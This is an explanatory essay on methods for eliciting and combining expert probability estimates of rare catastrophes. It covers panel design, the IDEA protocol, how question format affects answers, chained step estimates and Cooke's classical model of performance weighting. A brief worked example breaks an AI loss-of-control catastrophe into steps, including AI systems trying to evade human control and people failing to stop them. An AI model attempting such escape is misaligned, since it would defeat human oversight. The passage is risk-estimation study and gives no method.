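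A better method is to start with a defined list, such as everyone who published at certain conferences, and invite a random sample. Karger would like to do this with a list of about 2,000 people. AI Impacts started with such a list, but only about one in seven people it invited took part. Organisers could randomly pick 50 of the people who refused and pay them well to answer one question. If their median is close to the panel's, self-selection probably hasn't biased the result much. Shorter questionnaires also help. After the tournament, the institute chose to survey 100 nuclear experts rather than ask them to spend months on an online platform.

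### Staff of the AI companies

Employees of AI laboratories know what unreleased models can do and how well the safeguards work, so a panel without them would lack important knowledge. But they may also have a financial interest in the answer. An employee who owns shares could lose money if a high estimate led to strict regulation, or might gain if it made the company's product seem extraordinarily powerful. Some may fear for their jobs if they contradict their employer. These pressures could bias estimates upwards or downwards, so organisers can't correct for them with a simple adjustment.

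Laboratory staff are also self-selected. Someone who thinks building advanced AI is reckless may refuse to join a laboratory, or resign as Jacob Coxon did, while someone else may join a safety team because the danger seems so great. Outsiders have interests too. A charity that campaigns about AI risk needs donors to stay worried. Astronomers who want a new telescope have a reason to stress the danger from asteroids, but unlike the charity, they have a catalogue that other people can check.

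Organisers should publish each member's employer and financial interests, limit the number of members from any one company, and report the median estimate with and without laboratory staff. If the two medians differ widely, the staff could present evidence to the panel without having their own estimates counted. SSHAC earthquake studies use a related distinction between arguing for a model and evaluating it.

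### The IDEA protocol

Once organisers have chosen a panel, they can use the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) to get an answer from it. Researchers have used the protocol in environmental risk assessment and political science. The following example applies it to estimating the probability that an AI event other than a pandemic causes a global catastrophe by the end of 2050.

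Each expert reads the same question and background material and answers alone, so that the first person to speak doesn't influence everyone else. Experts give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and then a best guess, and say how confident they are that the true value lies within their range. Asking for the extremes first discourages them from settling on a number and putting a narrow range around it. For an event that happens once or not at all, the range is best understood as how far the expert's own probability might move with better evidence.

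To compare the experts' ranges, the facilitator converts them to the same level of confidence. Suppose one expert's best guess is 2%, with a range from 0.5% to 6% and 60% confidence. The usual way to get an 80% range is to multiply the distance from the best guess to each end by 80/60. The lower end is 1.5 percentage points below the best guess, so it moves to 2 points below, which is zero. But the expert never meant that catastrophe might be impossible. For small probabilities it makes more sense to stretch the ratios. The best guess is 4 times the lower end, and 4 raised to the power 80/60 is 6.3, so the new lower end is 2% divided by 6.3, or about 0.3%. The same method moves the upper end to 8.7%.

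Next, the experts see one another's answers, usually without names, and discuss why they differ. The facilitator looks for misread questions and evidence that only some people had seen, and doesn't press anyone to agree. Everyone then makes a second estimate alone. The result might look like this:

| Expert | First estimate | What came up in the discussion | Second estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | Had forgotten wars that AI systems might start by mistake | 0.5% |
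| B | 0.5% | Heard nothing new | 0.5% |
| C | 2% | Heard good arguments on both sides | 2% |
| D | 5% | Learned of a safeguard already in use | 4% |
| E | 20% | Had counted takeovers that people survive | 6% |

The median is 2% both times, but the ratio of the highest estimate to the lowest fell from 200 to 12. Most of the original gap came from two people who were answering a different question. The last step, aggregation, combines the second estimates into one figure and can give more weight to experts who do well on calibration questions.

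In a classic Delphi study, by contrast, the experts stay anonymous and never talk to one another. This prevents a famous professor from dominating the group, but makes it harder to clear up a misunderstanding like expert E's. In SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, experts make private judgements, then meet and agree on a single probability distribution, the one that a rational, impartial observer might hold after listening to the discussion. This is useful for an engineer who needs one input for a calculation. For AI catastrophe, where careful people's estimates differ by factors of a thousand, the agreed distribution could suggest a consensus that doesn't exist. IDEA suits the subject better because it keeps the individual answers.

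The quality of the discussion matters a great deal, and it was uneven in the 2022 tournament, where people wrote comments on an online platform instead of talking. One participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and often waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time the details had faded. This participant had a dozen teammates, mostly anonymous usernames, and would have found a team of three to five more engaging. Karger read the exchanges and thought some were excellent, but compared others to two ten-year-olds arguing about something they didn't understand. He would now ask fewer questions and structure the debates more. Morris describes one such structure, in which each side must show that it fully understands the other's argument before rebutting it.

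### Why tiny probabilities are hard

Small probabilities are hard to estimate even when there are data. *What are we weighting for?* (2020) shows that the absolute error gets smaller as an event becomes rarer, but the error relative to the probability grows. If an event has a probability p each year and someone keeps records for T years, the expected count is pT. Chance typically moves the count by about √(pT), so the relative error is about

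√(pT) / pT = 1 / √(pT)

Over 1,000 years, an event with a 10% annual chance should happen about 100 times, so an estimate of its probability from the record has a relative error of 10%. An event with a 0.1% annual chance should happen about once, which raises the relative error to 100%. Someone keeping records could easily see no such event and conclude that it never happens.

Experts also find small probabilities hard to think about. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes doctors estimating probabilities for cancer of the oesophagus, a rare disease in the Netherlands. They marked their answers on a line labelled only 0, 0.5 and 1, and with so little guidance they seemed to space their marks to look neat. When the researchers asked them to picture a hundred patients with particular characteristics, many of the cases were too rare to imagine. According to teaching slides in UMass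 Chan Medical School's *Effective Communication of Risk and Uncertainty with Non-Experts*, even highly numerate people don't distinguish well between 0.017% and 0.000014%, although the first is about 1,200 times the second.

Karger cites Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, whom a journalist asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction. Khan said she was optimistic, then put it at about 15%. To some people that figure is frighteningly high, but others may use it to mean "probably not". According to Morris, people usually treat a very unlikely event as impossible, but tend to give it too much weight once somebody asks them to think about it. Asking the question can therefore change the belief that the organisers are trying to measure.

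### Percentages and "1 in X"

The Forecasting Research Institute saw how large these effects can be when it surveyed the public alongside the tournament. It recruited 912 college graduates through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and asked them for percentages. In a follow-up, it gave respondents from the same sample ten examples of events with known probabilities. These included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning at some point in one's life (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then filled in X in "1 in X" for each risk. The medians were as follows:

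| Outcome by 2100 | Percentage, no examples | "1 in X", with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

The second answer was 750,000 times lower than the first for extinction from any cause and 600,000 times lower for extinction from AI. Estimates of catastrophe also fell sharply.

The lower answers look too low to be treated as corrections. Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from asteroids alone at 1 in a million over a century, which is 15 times the public's second estimate for extinction from all causes. And when the institute removed the rarest examples from the list, several people chose the lowest number left, which suggests they weren't estimating the probability. Karger thinks they may have been badly calibrated, or may just have been trying to say that the risk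 was very low.

The ratio between the two risks hardly changed, with the median for AI at 40% of the median for all causes in percentages and 50% in the "1 in X" format. People seem to have been far more consistent about how AI compares with other dangers than about how large any of the dangers is. Some of this consistency could have come from people giving nearly the same tiny number for everything. Even so, it is a good reason to use the same format for every hazard, since the comparison would have been worthless if the institute had asked about AI in percentages and asteroids as "1 in X".

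The follow-up changed the format and added examples at the same time, so it can't show how much each contributed. Readers of the institute's announcement disagreed about this. One expected "1 in X" to lower the answers by itself, because people associate it with lotteries and percentages with elections. Another thought the long list of rare events was the main cause, and proposed testing percentages with rare examples against "1 in X" with common ones, such as a die landing on five. A full experiment would assign people at random to four versions:

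| | No examples | Rare-event examples |
|---|---|---|
| **Percentage** | Version 1 | Version 2 |
| **"1 in X"** | Version 3 | Version 4 |

Comparing versions 1 and 3 would show the effect of the format, and comparing 1 and 2 would show the effect of the examples. Version 4 would show whether the two together change the answers more than their separate effects suggest. The institute's figures come from versions 1 and 4.

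Superforecasters and experts may be less sensitive to the wording than the public. An employee of the institute argued that most of the experts already had considered views on these risks and that superforecasters are more fluent with probabilities. A critic replied that even a smaller effect could be enormous. The public's answers fell by nearly six powers of ten, and a fall of three would still turn 1% into 1 in 100,000. As of Karger's 2024 interview, the institute had not tested either group. Until someone does, we won't know how much asking for a percentage affected an expert median of 3% for extinction by AI, but the effect could be large.

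Karger also described a large experiment at the institute, led by Pavel Atanasov, that tests ways of asking about rare events whose true rates the researchers know. After a few hundred people had made forecasts, some ways of asking were producing more accurate answers than others, though he warned that this might not hold up. He demonstrated the idea on his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, who first put an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting at below 1 in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. The true figure is around 1 in 50,000. The lightning figure helped her, but lightning and stings are similar risks, and someone estimating the risk from AI has no similar event with a known rate to use as a comparison.

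Morris sets out two other tests. Researchers can check whether forecasters contradict themselves when comparing several tiny probabilities, and whether they are accurate in simulated worlds where the researchers control the true answer. Without waiting for the results, organisers of a new panel can assign its members at random to different formats, spread the examples evenly from 1 in 2 to 1 in 100 million, and publish the medians for each format. They should also let people write any number they like. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum, reporting on research by Barbara Mellers and Jeffrey Friedman, notes that forcing forecasts into a few broad categories makes them less accurate, especially for very rare events.

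### Breaking the question into steps

Another way to avoid asking for a tiny probability is to ask for several larger ones and multiply them. A loss of control that leads to catastrophe by 2050 might need four things to happen:

| Step, assuming the earlier ones have happened | Probability |
|---|---|
| Developers build AI systems that could evade human control | 60% |
| At least one of these systems tries to | 30% |
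| People fail to stop it | 20% |
| More than 10% of humanity dies as a result | 30% |

The probability of the whole chain is 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.0108, or about 1.1%. Each of the four numbers is large enough to imagine, and two experts whose totals differ can find out which step they disagree about.

It is easy to forget that each probability has to take the earlier steps as given. Suppose there is a 1-in-4 chance that AI is inherently hard to control. If it is hard, there is a 90% chance that a system tries to escape and a 50% chance that people then fail to stop it. If it is easy, both chances are 10%. Averaged over the two cases, the chance of an attempt is 30% and the chance of failing to stop one is 20%, as in the table. But the two steps tend to go wrong together. The chance that both do is

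0.25 × 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.12

This is twice the 6% you get by multiplying 30% by 20%. An expert who remembered that an attempt had already happened would have realised that AI was probably hard to control and put the third step at 40%, which would make the chance of catastrophe about 2.2%.

A chain also leaves out every other route to the same outcome. If there is a 1.5% chance that people cause a catastrophe by misusing AI systems they still control, the total rises to about 3.7%. Reporting only the chain would miss two fifths of the risk. This error always makes the total too low, since adding a route can't reduce it.

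Splitting a chain into more steps can also lower the final estimate. Some people are reluctant to give any step a probability above 90%, even when it is nearly certain. If they give 90% to each of ten such steps, the product is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, although the true figure might be close to 100%. Psychologists have described a related "unlikelihood effect", in which people judge an outcome less likely after learning the probability of each separate path to it. Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024), in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, reanalysed the original experiments and found that a small group of people with extremely low answers accounted for much of the effect. Organisers should therefore check individual answers before concluding that the steps have lowered everyone's estimates.

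Organisers can check for consistency by asking each expert for the overall probability first and the probability of each step later, then showing them both results. If the direct answer is 5% and the steps multiply to 0.2%, the expert has to decide which to change. The organisers should multiply each expert's own step probabilities before combining the experts' results, because a chain made from the median answer at each step may not match any expert's beliefs.

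### How risk modellers do it

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, developed a detailed version of this approach at SaferAI, an AI safety organisation. They tested it mainly on cyberattacks, which they cover in a companion paper. For each scenario, they estimate yearly damage as

number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

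Murray and colleagues first estimate the risk without AI, using historical rates where they can, and then estimate how much AI adds. If 50 criminal groups each make 4 attempts a year, with a 5% chance of success and $2 million of damage per success, the expected damage without AI is $20 million a year. If AI doubles both the number of attempts and the chance of success, it rises to $80 million. Murray and colleagues note that a loss of control has no such baseline, since it can't happen without AI.

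To estimate what AI adds, they link each part of the risk model to a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for testing AI systems. They arrange the tasks by difficulty and choose about five. For each one, they ask experts to suppose it is the hardest task an AI model can reliably do, and to estimate the chance that, for example, a criminal group with that model could write a certain kind of malware. When a better AI model comes out, they can use its benchmark score to update the risk without asking the experts again. This stops working once AI models can solve every task in the benchmark, so someone has to keep finding harder ones.

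Murray and colleagues use the IDEA protocol, in which experts give a best guess, a range and a level of confidence for each number. A computer then repeatedly draws random values from the experts' ranges and runs them through the model to produce a distribution of possible damage. The researchers also try using language models as additional estimators. This saves money, but on a question about AI catastrophe, AI companies would have trained some of the estimators.

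Their rules for splitting a scenario help avoid several of the problems above. They split a step only until an expert can estimate it, and leave it whole if there are good data for it. They avoid steps whose outcome would send the attack down a different path, steps that the attacker could do without, and steps that could fail only for a reason already counted. They accept that finer detail has drawbacks. It can lose the allowance that experts judging a broad step may make for routes nobody has listed, and experts judging narrow steps may each imagine a different attack.

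To check their reviewers, they secretly altered 3 of the 12 probabilities they sent to one cybersecurity expert, along with the reasons for them. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging but very limited evidence, because it shows only that the expert could spot a bad estimate in a field with plenty of real attacks to learn from. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that there are few data on harm from AI for testing such models. A cyber model could at least be tested within a few years, because attacks happen all the time. A model of global catastrophe would have to be tested on its early steps, such as escape attempts, which might be common enough to count.

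### When the model may be wrong

A chain can give a probability as small as its steps allow, but the answer is no more reliable than the reasoning behind it. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made this point in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), using the example of fears that the Large Hadron Collider, a giant particle accelerator near Geneva, might destroy the Earth. Physicists had argued that the risk was minute. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg pointed out that the probability of a disaster X also depends on whether the argument A is sound:

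P(X) = P(X given A is sound) × P(A is sound) + P(X given A is flawed) × P(A is flawed)

Suppose the risk is 1 in a billion if an argument is sound, but there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the argument contains a serious mistake, and the risk is 1 in 10,000 if it does. The possibility of a mistake then adds 1 in 10 million to the total risk, which is 100 times the risk calculated in the argument. Serious mistakes happen even in careful work. The designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb, which the United States tested in 1954, expected an explosion of about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would hardly react.

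Small probability estimates for natural hazards are also sensitive to errors in their assumptions. Jean-Marc Salotti's estimate of a 1 in 300 million chance of extinction by an asteroid this century depends on assumptions about what people could survive. If there is a 1% chance that these assumptions are badly wrong, and in that case Ord's estimate of 1 in a million is right, the combined estimate is about 1 in 75 million, four times Salotti's figure.

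For AI, the effect depends on how low the original estimate was. Suppose two experts each accept a 10% chance that their chain leaves out something important, and would put the risk at 5% if it did. If the first expert's chain gave 2.2%, that estimate rises only to about 2.5%. If the second expert's chain gave 1 in 10 million, that estimate rises to 0.5%, which is 50,000 times higher. Almost all of the new figure comes from a guess about what the chain left out. To keep an estimate near 1 in 10 million, the second expert would have to be almost certain that the chain was right.

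## Scoring experts on calibration questions

Calibration questions let organisers give more weight to the experts who answer them best. The best-known method is the classical model, which Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed in the 1980s. The volcanologists on Montserrat used it, and so have panels on nuclear safety, food poisoning and melting ice sheets.

### The accuracy score

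A panel for the Centers for Disease Control, the US public health agency, included 48 experts on food-borne illness. For one of their 14 calibration questions, the experts had to estimate how many of 11,277 raw ground beef samples tested for Salmonella in 2016 were positive. The answer was 200.

Experts in the classical model give three numbers for each question. They should think there is a 5% chance that the answer is below the first number, a 50% chance that it is below the second and a 95% chance that it is below the third, so the first and third numbers are the ends of a 90% range. The three numbers divide the possible answers into four intervals. If an expert is well calibrated, the true answers to many questions will fall in these intervals about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

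One question shows very little, because even a perfect expert's 90% range misses the answer one time in ten. After n questions, the organisers count how many true answers fell in each interval and compare the observed shares, s, with the expected shares, p. The measure of the gap between them, set out in *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*, is

2nI(s, p) = 2n × [s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)]

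An interval with no answers in it adds zero to the total. If the shares match exactly, the total is zero because every logarithm is zero, and it grows as the match gets worse.

Suppose Ada answers ten questions, and the true answers fall 2-3-3-2 across her four intervals. Her 90% ranges missed four times out of ten, when they should have missed about once. Her total is

20 × [0.2 ln(0.2/0.05) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.45) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.45) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.05)] = 6.2

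To judge whether 6.2 is large, the organisers calculate how often an expert whose ranges were exactly right would get a total at least that large by chance. For such an expert, 2nI approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, because the four shares must add up to 1 and any three of them determine the fourth. The chance of 6.2 or more is about 0.10. This p-value is Ada's statistical accuracy score. It measures how compatible her results are with the claim that her ranges are exactly right, which is different from the probability that the claim is true.

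Ben's true answers fall 4-1-1-4, so eight of his ten ranges missed. His total is 27.3, which gives him a score (the p-value) of about 0.000005. He missed twice as often as Ada, but her score is about 19,000 times his. Cleo's true answers fall 1-4-4-1, as close to the ideal as ten questions allow, and she scores 0.83.

An expert can also be too cautious, giving ranges so wide that they never miss. If the answers fall 0-5-5-0, the accuracy score is still 0.55, because a lack of misses on only ten questions is weak evidence that the ranges are too wide. The accuracy score therefore does little to discourage vagueness, which is why there is also an information score.

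### Information and weights

The information score measures how narrow an expert's ranges are compared with a broad background range. For each question, the organisers find the smallest range that contains every expert's three numbers and the true answer, and usually extend it by 10% at each end. If r₁ to r₄ are the shares of this background range that the expert's four intervals cover, the score for the question is

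p₁ ln(p₁/r₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/r₂) + p₃ ln(p₃/r₃) + p₄ ln(p₄/r₄)

The expert's overall information score is the average of their scores on all the questions. Suppose the background range for one question runs from 0 to 100. Ada's three numbers are 20, 40 and 60, which divide the range into intervals covering 20%, 20%, 20% and 40% of it, and she scores 0.56. Ben's numbers are 30, 40 and 50. His range is half as wide as Ada's, and he scores 1.14, about twice as much. Ben can raise this score as much as he likes by bringing his numbers closer together, even if he knows nothing about the question.

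An expert's weight is proportional to

statistical accuracy × information

as long as the accuracy score reaches a cut-off. Experts below the cut-off get no weight. Suppose the figures above are Ada's and Ben's averages over all ten questions, and Cleo, whose ranges are wide, averages 0.30. Before any cut-off, the weights are as follows:

| Expert | True answers in each interval | Statistical accuracy | Information | Product | Share of the weight |
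|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 2-3-3-2 | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.056 | 18% |
| Ben | 4-1-1-4 | 0.000005 | 1.15 | 0.000006 | 0.002% |
| Cleo | 1-4-4-1 | 0.83 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 82% |

Ben's narrow ranges don't help him, because accuracy scores vary by factors of thousands, while information scores usually vary by a factor of less than ten. In practice, information scores only matter when comparing experts whose accuracy is fairly similar.

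The last step is to mix the experts' distributions in proportion to their weights. If the three experts put the chance of some event at 2%, 20% and 5%, Ben's 20% can be left out because his weight is close to zero. The weighted mixture is then 0.18 × 2% + 0.82 × 5%, or about 4.5%. Equal weights would give 9%.

For a quantity, the organisers average the probabilities that the experts give to each possible value, rather than the three numbers each expert states. If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the ends gives 5 to 6, which neither of them believes. Averaging the probabilities gives a mixture that covers both ranges, so readers can see that the experts disagree. In the Salmonella question, the average of the 48 median estimates was 533, but the median of the mixture was close to the true answer of 200, with or without performance weights.

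The cut-off is needed so that experts who want as much weight as possible do best in the long run by giving numbers they really believe. This doesn't determine how high the cut-off should be, so the organisers try different ones. Each time, they score the mixture on the calibration questions as if it were another expert, and they keep the cut-off that gives it the highest product of accuracy and information. With Ada, Ben and Cleo, there are only three options: keep everyone, drop Ben, or rely on Cleo alone.

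### How experts have scored

Giving accurate 90% ranges for unfamiliar quantities is hard, even for experts. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) reviewed 49 classical-model studies from after 2006, on subjects from volcanoes and invasive carp to air traffic control. The studies had 530 experts and 580 calibration questions, drawn from the experts' own fields. Only 140 of the experts, or 26%, had an accuracy score of at least 0.05. If all of them had been well calibrated, about 95% should have reached that score.

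*Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) found almost the same failure rate, 75%, among 453 experts in a partly overlapping set of 45 studies. Most of the failures seem to come from overconfidence. *Convolution of Scale Invariant Continuous Ranked Probability Scores* (Nane and Cooke, 2023) describes overconfidence as common in these data and underconfidence as rare.

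Within a panel, the best accuracy score is usually at least 10,000 times the worst, and most panels have one or two people who pass. The basic case for weighting experts is that counting all ten members of a panel equally seems wasteful if only one of them can judge uncertainty.

An equally weighted mixture of experts' probability distributions is often well calibrated even when most of the experts are not. If ten overconfident experts disagree, their mixture is broad and its range usually contains the true answer, but it may be too broad to be of much use.

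Cooke and colleagues also looked at how close the middle of each mixture came to the truth. The simplest method, averaging the experts' middle estimates, had a typical error 1.46 times that of an equally weighted mixture and 1.65 times that of a performance-weighted one. They describe these as improvements of 46% and 65%, but switching from simple averaging to the performance-weighted mixture reduces the error by 39%, not 65%. Going from equal weights to performance weights reduces it by only about 12%, because 1.46 divided by 1.65 is 0.88. Most of the gain came from asking for ranges and mixing them properly, which doesn't require any calibration questions.

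Even the 12% is probably too favourable, since these predictions were for the same questions that had set the weights.

### Testing the weights on new questions

Performance weights have a built-in advantage when researchers judge them on the same questions used to set them, just as the three pupils who did best on a test will beat the class average on that test even if everyone was guessing. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) makes this objection to an early review in which performance weights beat equal weights in 44 of 45 studies. The review also compared them using the classical model's own score, which is accuracy times information.

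Organisers seldom learn the answers to the target questions, so researchers set the weights using some of the calibration questions and test them on the others. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, was the first to argue forcefully for such tests. He left out one question at a time, calculated the weights from the remaining questions and tested them on the omitted one. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, but chance alone would produce a result at least that good about one time in five.

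Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, replied that leaving out one question biases the test. Removing a question that Ada answered badly raises her weight just before the test on that question. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, illustrate this with a coin. One expert says it has an 80% chance of landing heads and another says 20%. After five heads and five tails, the experts deserve equal weight, and their mixture gives heads a 50% probability. If one of the tails is left out, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second. The mixture then gives tails a probability of only 32% and is tested on the missing tail. Likewise, leaving out one of the heads lowers the probability of heads to 32%.

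The example is correct, but it depends on the even split. If the coin had landed heads seven times out of ten, the first expert would have had almost all the weight even if any one toss were left out. The bias is therefore worst when two experts are nearly tied. The example also shows how much a single question can change the weights, which is a reason to doubt them.

Cooke's alternative was to split the questions in half, set the weights with one half and test them on the other, then swap the halves. This requires many questions, and only 13 studies had enough. Justin Eggstaff and colleagues later tested every possible split in 62 studies. Colson and Cooke ran Eggstaff's code on newer studies, but focused on splits that used about 80% of the questions to set the weights, because smaller sets gave very erratic weights. A study with ten questions has 45 such splits, each using eight questions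 to set the weights. Cooke and colleagues then extended this analysis from 33 studies to 49.

| Test | Performance weights won | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Same questions for setting and testing | 44 | 45 studies |
| One question left out at a time (Clemen) | 9 | 14 studies |
| Questions split in half (Cooke) | 20 | 26 runs from 13 studies |
| Every possible split (Eggstaff and colleagues) | 45 | 62 studies |
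| Splits with 80% for setting (Colson and Cooke) | 26 | 33 studies |
| The same, with more studies (Cooke and colleagues) | 42 | 49 studies |

If the two kinds of weights were equally good, the chance of winning 42 or more out of 49 would be about 1 in 5 million. Two analyses by Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng, which also left out one question at a time, were less favourable. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weights in 28 studies but none when they expanded the analysis to 40. Colson and Cooke point out that some of Lin and Cheng's scores don't match those from the standard software. Still, it seems fairly clear that performance weights usually beat equal weights on new questions of the same kind, by the classical model's own measure.

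Weighting experts by performance helps much less on new questions than on the questions used to set the weights. In Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, the performance-weighted mixture's combined score was typically 3.4 times that of the equally weighted mixture on the questions used to set the weights, but 1.4 times on new questions.

The performance-weighted mixtures did better overall on new questions in the 49 studies because they were more informative, with ranges very roughly half as wide. Their average accuracy score was lower, at 0.43 compared with 0.54 for equal weights. (An expert whose ranges were exactly right would average 0.5.) An engineer choosing the thickness of a pipe might accept slightly less reliable ranges in return for much narrower ones, but someone worried about a rare disaster might not, because the disaster lies in the part of the distribution that a narrower range is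 most likely to cut off.

Performance weights sometimes fail. In a study of surgical procedures in San Diego, they did better than equal weights on the original questions but worse on new ones, however many questions Colson and Cooke used to set them. The best predictor of whether the weights will work is the quality of the best expert. Cooke and colleagues found that performance weights typically doubled the combined score on new questions in studies where that expert's accuracy score was above 0.5, and raised it by about 20% in the others. The number of experts made little difference.

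### When one expert gets nearly all the weight

The classical model can give nearly all the weight to one expert, although people who convene a panel usually want to hear from all its members. Calleo gives the example of a study of political violence in which a single expert received 98.2% of the weight, despite scoring poorly. All 15 experts who answered every question had accuracy scores below 0.001, and the best cut-off was 0.000023, so any ordinary standard would have excluded the entire panel. The weights depend only on how experts compare with one another, so someone always ranks highest, even when the whole panel scores poorly.

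One reply is that experts with no weight still contribute, because they take part in the discussion and organisers can check how the result changes without the leading expert. *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination* adds that a low weight doesn't mean the organisers have rejected someone, because a few experts may already cover what the others would add. Cooke and colleagues also have evidence that concentrating the weight can be justified. Performance weights doubled the combined score on new questions when all the weight went to the best expert, and improved it by 40% when several experts shared the weight.

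Calleo's simulations suggest the opposite. He simulated panels of eight experts, some with badly calibrated ranges, and used 20 questions to set their weights. He then measured the error of the mixtures of their answers on 40 new questions, using a standard score for ranges that isn't part of the classical model. The results below are for questions that are independent of one another.

| Type of weights | Error compared with equal weights, half the experts badly calibrated | Error compared with equal weights, a quarter mildly miscalibrated |
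|---|---|---|
| With the best-scoring cut-off | 5% lower | 1% higher |
| With no cut-off | 17% lower | 16% lower |

The cut-off made the weights so uneven that the eight experts were effectively little more than one, compared with three or four without it. Even badly calibrated experts had some useful information, and giving them a little weight protected the result in case the most heavily weighted expert was a poor choice.

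Calleo simulated these experts, and real ones may have faults that the simulation left out. But some practitioners had already reached a similar view. Cooke wrote in 2008 that Willy Aspinall, who ran the Montserrat elicitations, preferred a cut-off low enough that everyone kept some weight. Cooke thought this didn't really fit the theory but had worked well in practice. An expert like Ben would still have almost no influence without a cut-off, so removing it mainly helps people with mediocre scores.

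### How much ten questions can show

Each expert in the 49 studies answered between 7 and 21 calibration questions, most often ten. If one of the true answers that fell below Ada's range had fallen just inside it, her results would be 1-4-3-2 and her accuracy score would rise from 0.10 to 0.31. If one more true answer had fallen below her range, her results would be 3-2-3-2 and her score would fall to 0.014. One answer can therefore triple her weight or cut it to about a seventh.

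The same thing happens in real panels. A 2018 study of ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 calibration questions. Cooke and colleagues recalculated the experts' weights using each of the 560 possible sets of 13 questions. Eight experts received some weight in at least one set, and seven of those eight ranged from no weight to all of it, depending on which three questions were left out. Cooke and colleagues accept that their tests support the method in general, but not the particular weights in any one study.

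The p-value is also only approximate with so few questions. Nane and Cooke say that the chi-squared approximation is not very good for small numbers, and that the classical model can probably detect only large differences between experts. Ada looks worse on a simple count of misses than her score of 0.10 suggests. A well-calibrated expert's 90% ranges would miss four or more times out of ten only 1.3% of the time.

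Asking experts more questions makes their scores more informative, but only slowly. Calleo simulated experts who each answered 30 independent questions, three times the usual number. Some gave ranges that were 65% of the correct width, so their "90%" ranges would contain the answer only about 71% of the time. Just 65% of these experts had accuracy scores below 0.05, as did 23% of those whose ranges were 80% of the correct width. Questions are even less informative when they depend on one another, for example because one surprise affects several of the answers.

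*A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) cites a calculation by the psychologists Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. No expert will answer that many questions. Defenders of Cooke's method can reply that the weights don't depend on such fine distinctions. Ten questions are enough to favour Cleo, whose ranges contained eight of the answers, over Ben, whose ranges contained two. But they aren't enough to rank Cleo against Ada, and the formula still gives Cleo more than four times Ada's weight because two questions went differently.

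Language models could answer far more calibration questions than people, who get tired. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) tried Cooke's weights on panels of language models. The weights helped most when some of the models were unreliable, and extra calibration questions made the weights more stable.

### Whether to weight experts at all

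Bolger and Rowe (2015), in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, argued that weighting experts unequally was unlikely to bring any significant benefit, mainly because it is hard to build a reliable and valid measure of expertise. A score can be unreliable because a different set of ten questions would change it, a problem that asking more questions would partly fix. It can also be invalid because it measures something other than knowledge of the subject. For example, a cautious generalist who gives sensible ranges for everything could outscore the person who understands volcanoes best, and more questions of the same kind would only make that result more certain.

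Cooke (2015) replied under the same title, objecting that Bolger and Rowe had ignored a lot of public data on how experts perform. In the title of their answer, they asserted that "only experimental evidence" would settle whether weighting is useful. They have a point, since nobody randomly assigned the published panels to different methods. But the data are the best evidence available, and Bolger and Rowe's doubts don't explain why performance weights did better in 42 of 49 studies.

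Cooke and colleagues tried to answer the charge of unreliability. If experts on a panel differ only by luck, it shouldn't matter who gave which answer. So for each question, they randomly reassigned the panel's answers among its experts, creating a scrambled panel in which each "expert" had answers from several people. They did this 1,000 times for each study. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average accuracy score was higher than in 95% of its scrambled versions. Luck alone would produce two or three such studies. They estimate that luck could account for the differences between experts in only about a fifth of the panels.

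This is good evidence that some people are better than others at judging uncertainty. Cooke and colleagues also argue that it shows performance weights are better than equal weights, but that doesn't follow. Experts could differ in skill even if ten questions were too few to identify the skilled ones, and equal weights might then be the safer choice. The scrambling also tests only each expert's answers to related questions in one study, so it can't show whether someone who is good at estimating Salmonella counts is also good at estimating the probability of something that has never happened.

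Much of the favourable evidence comes from Cooke and people who have worked with him, although they have published their data for others to check. In a small independent comparison in March 2019, Williams and colleagues asked medical experts about a new test for motor neurone disease, and combined the answers with equal weights, with the classical model and through a SHELF group discussion. All three methods did better than the individual experts, and SHELF did best. One panel is little evidence of which method is generally better, but the result does suggest that a good discussion can achieve some of what the weights are meant to.

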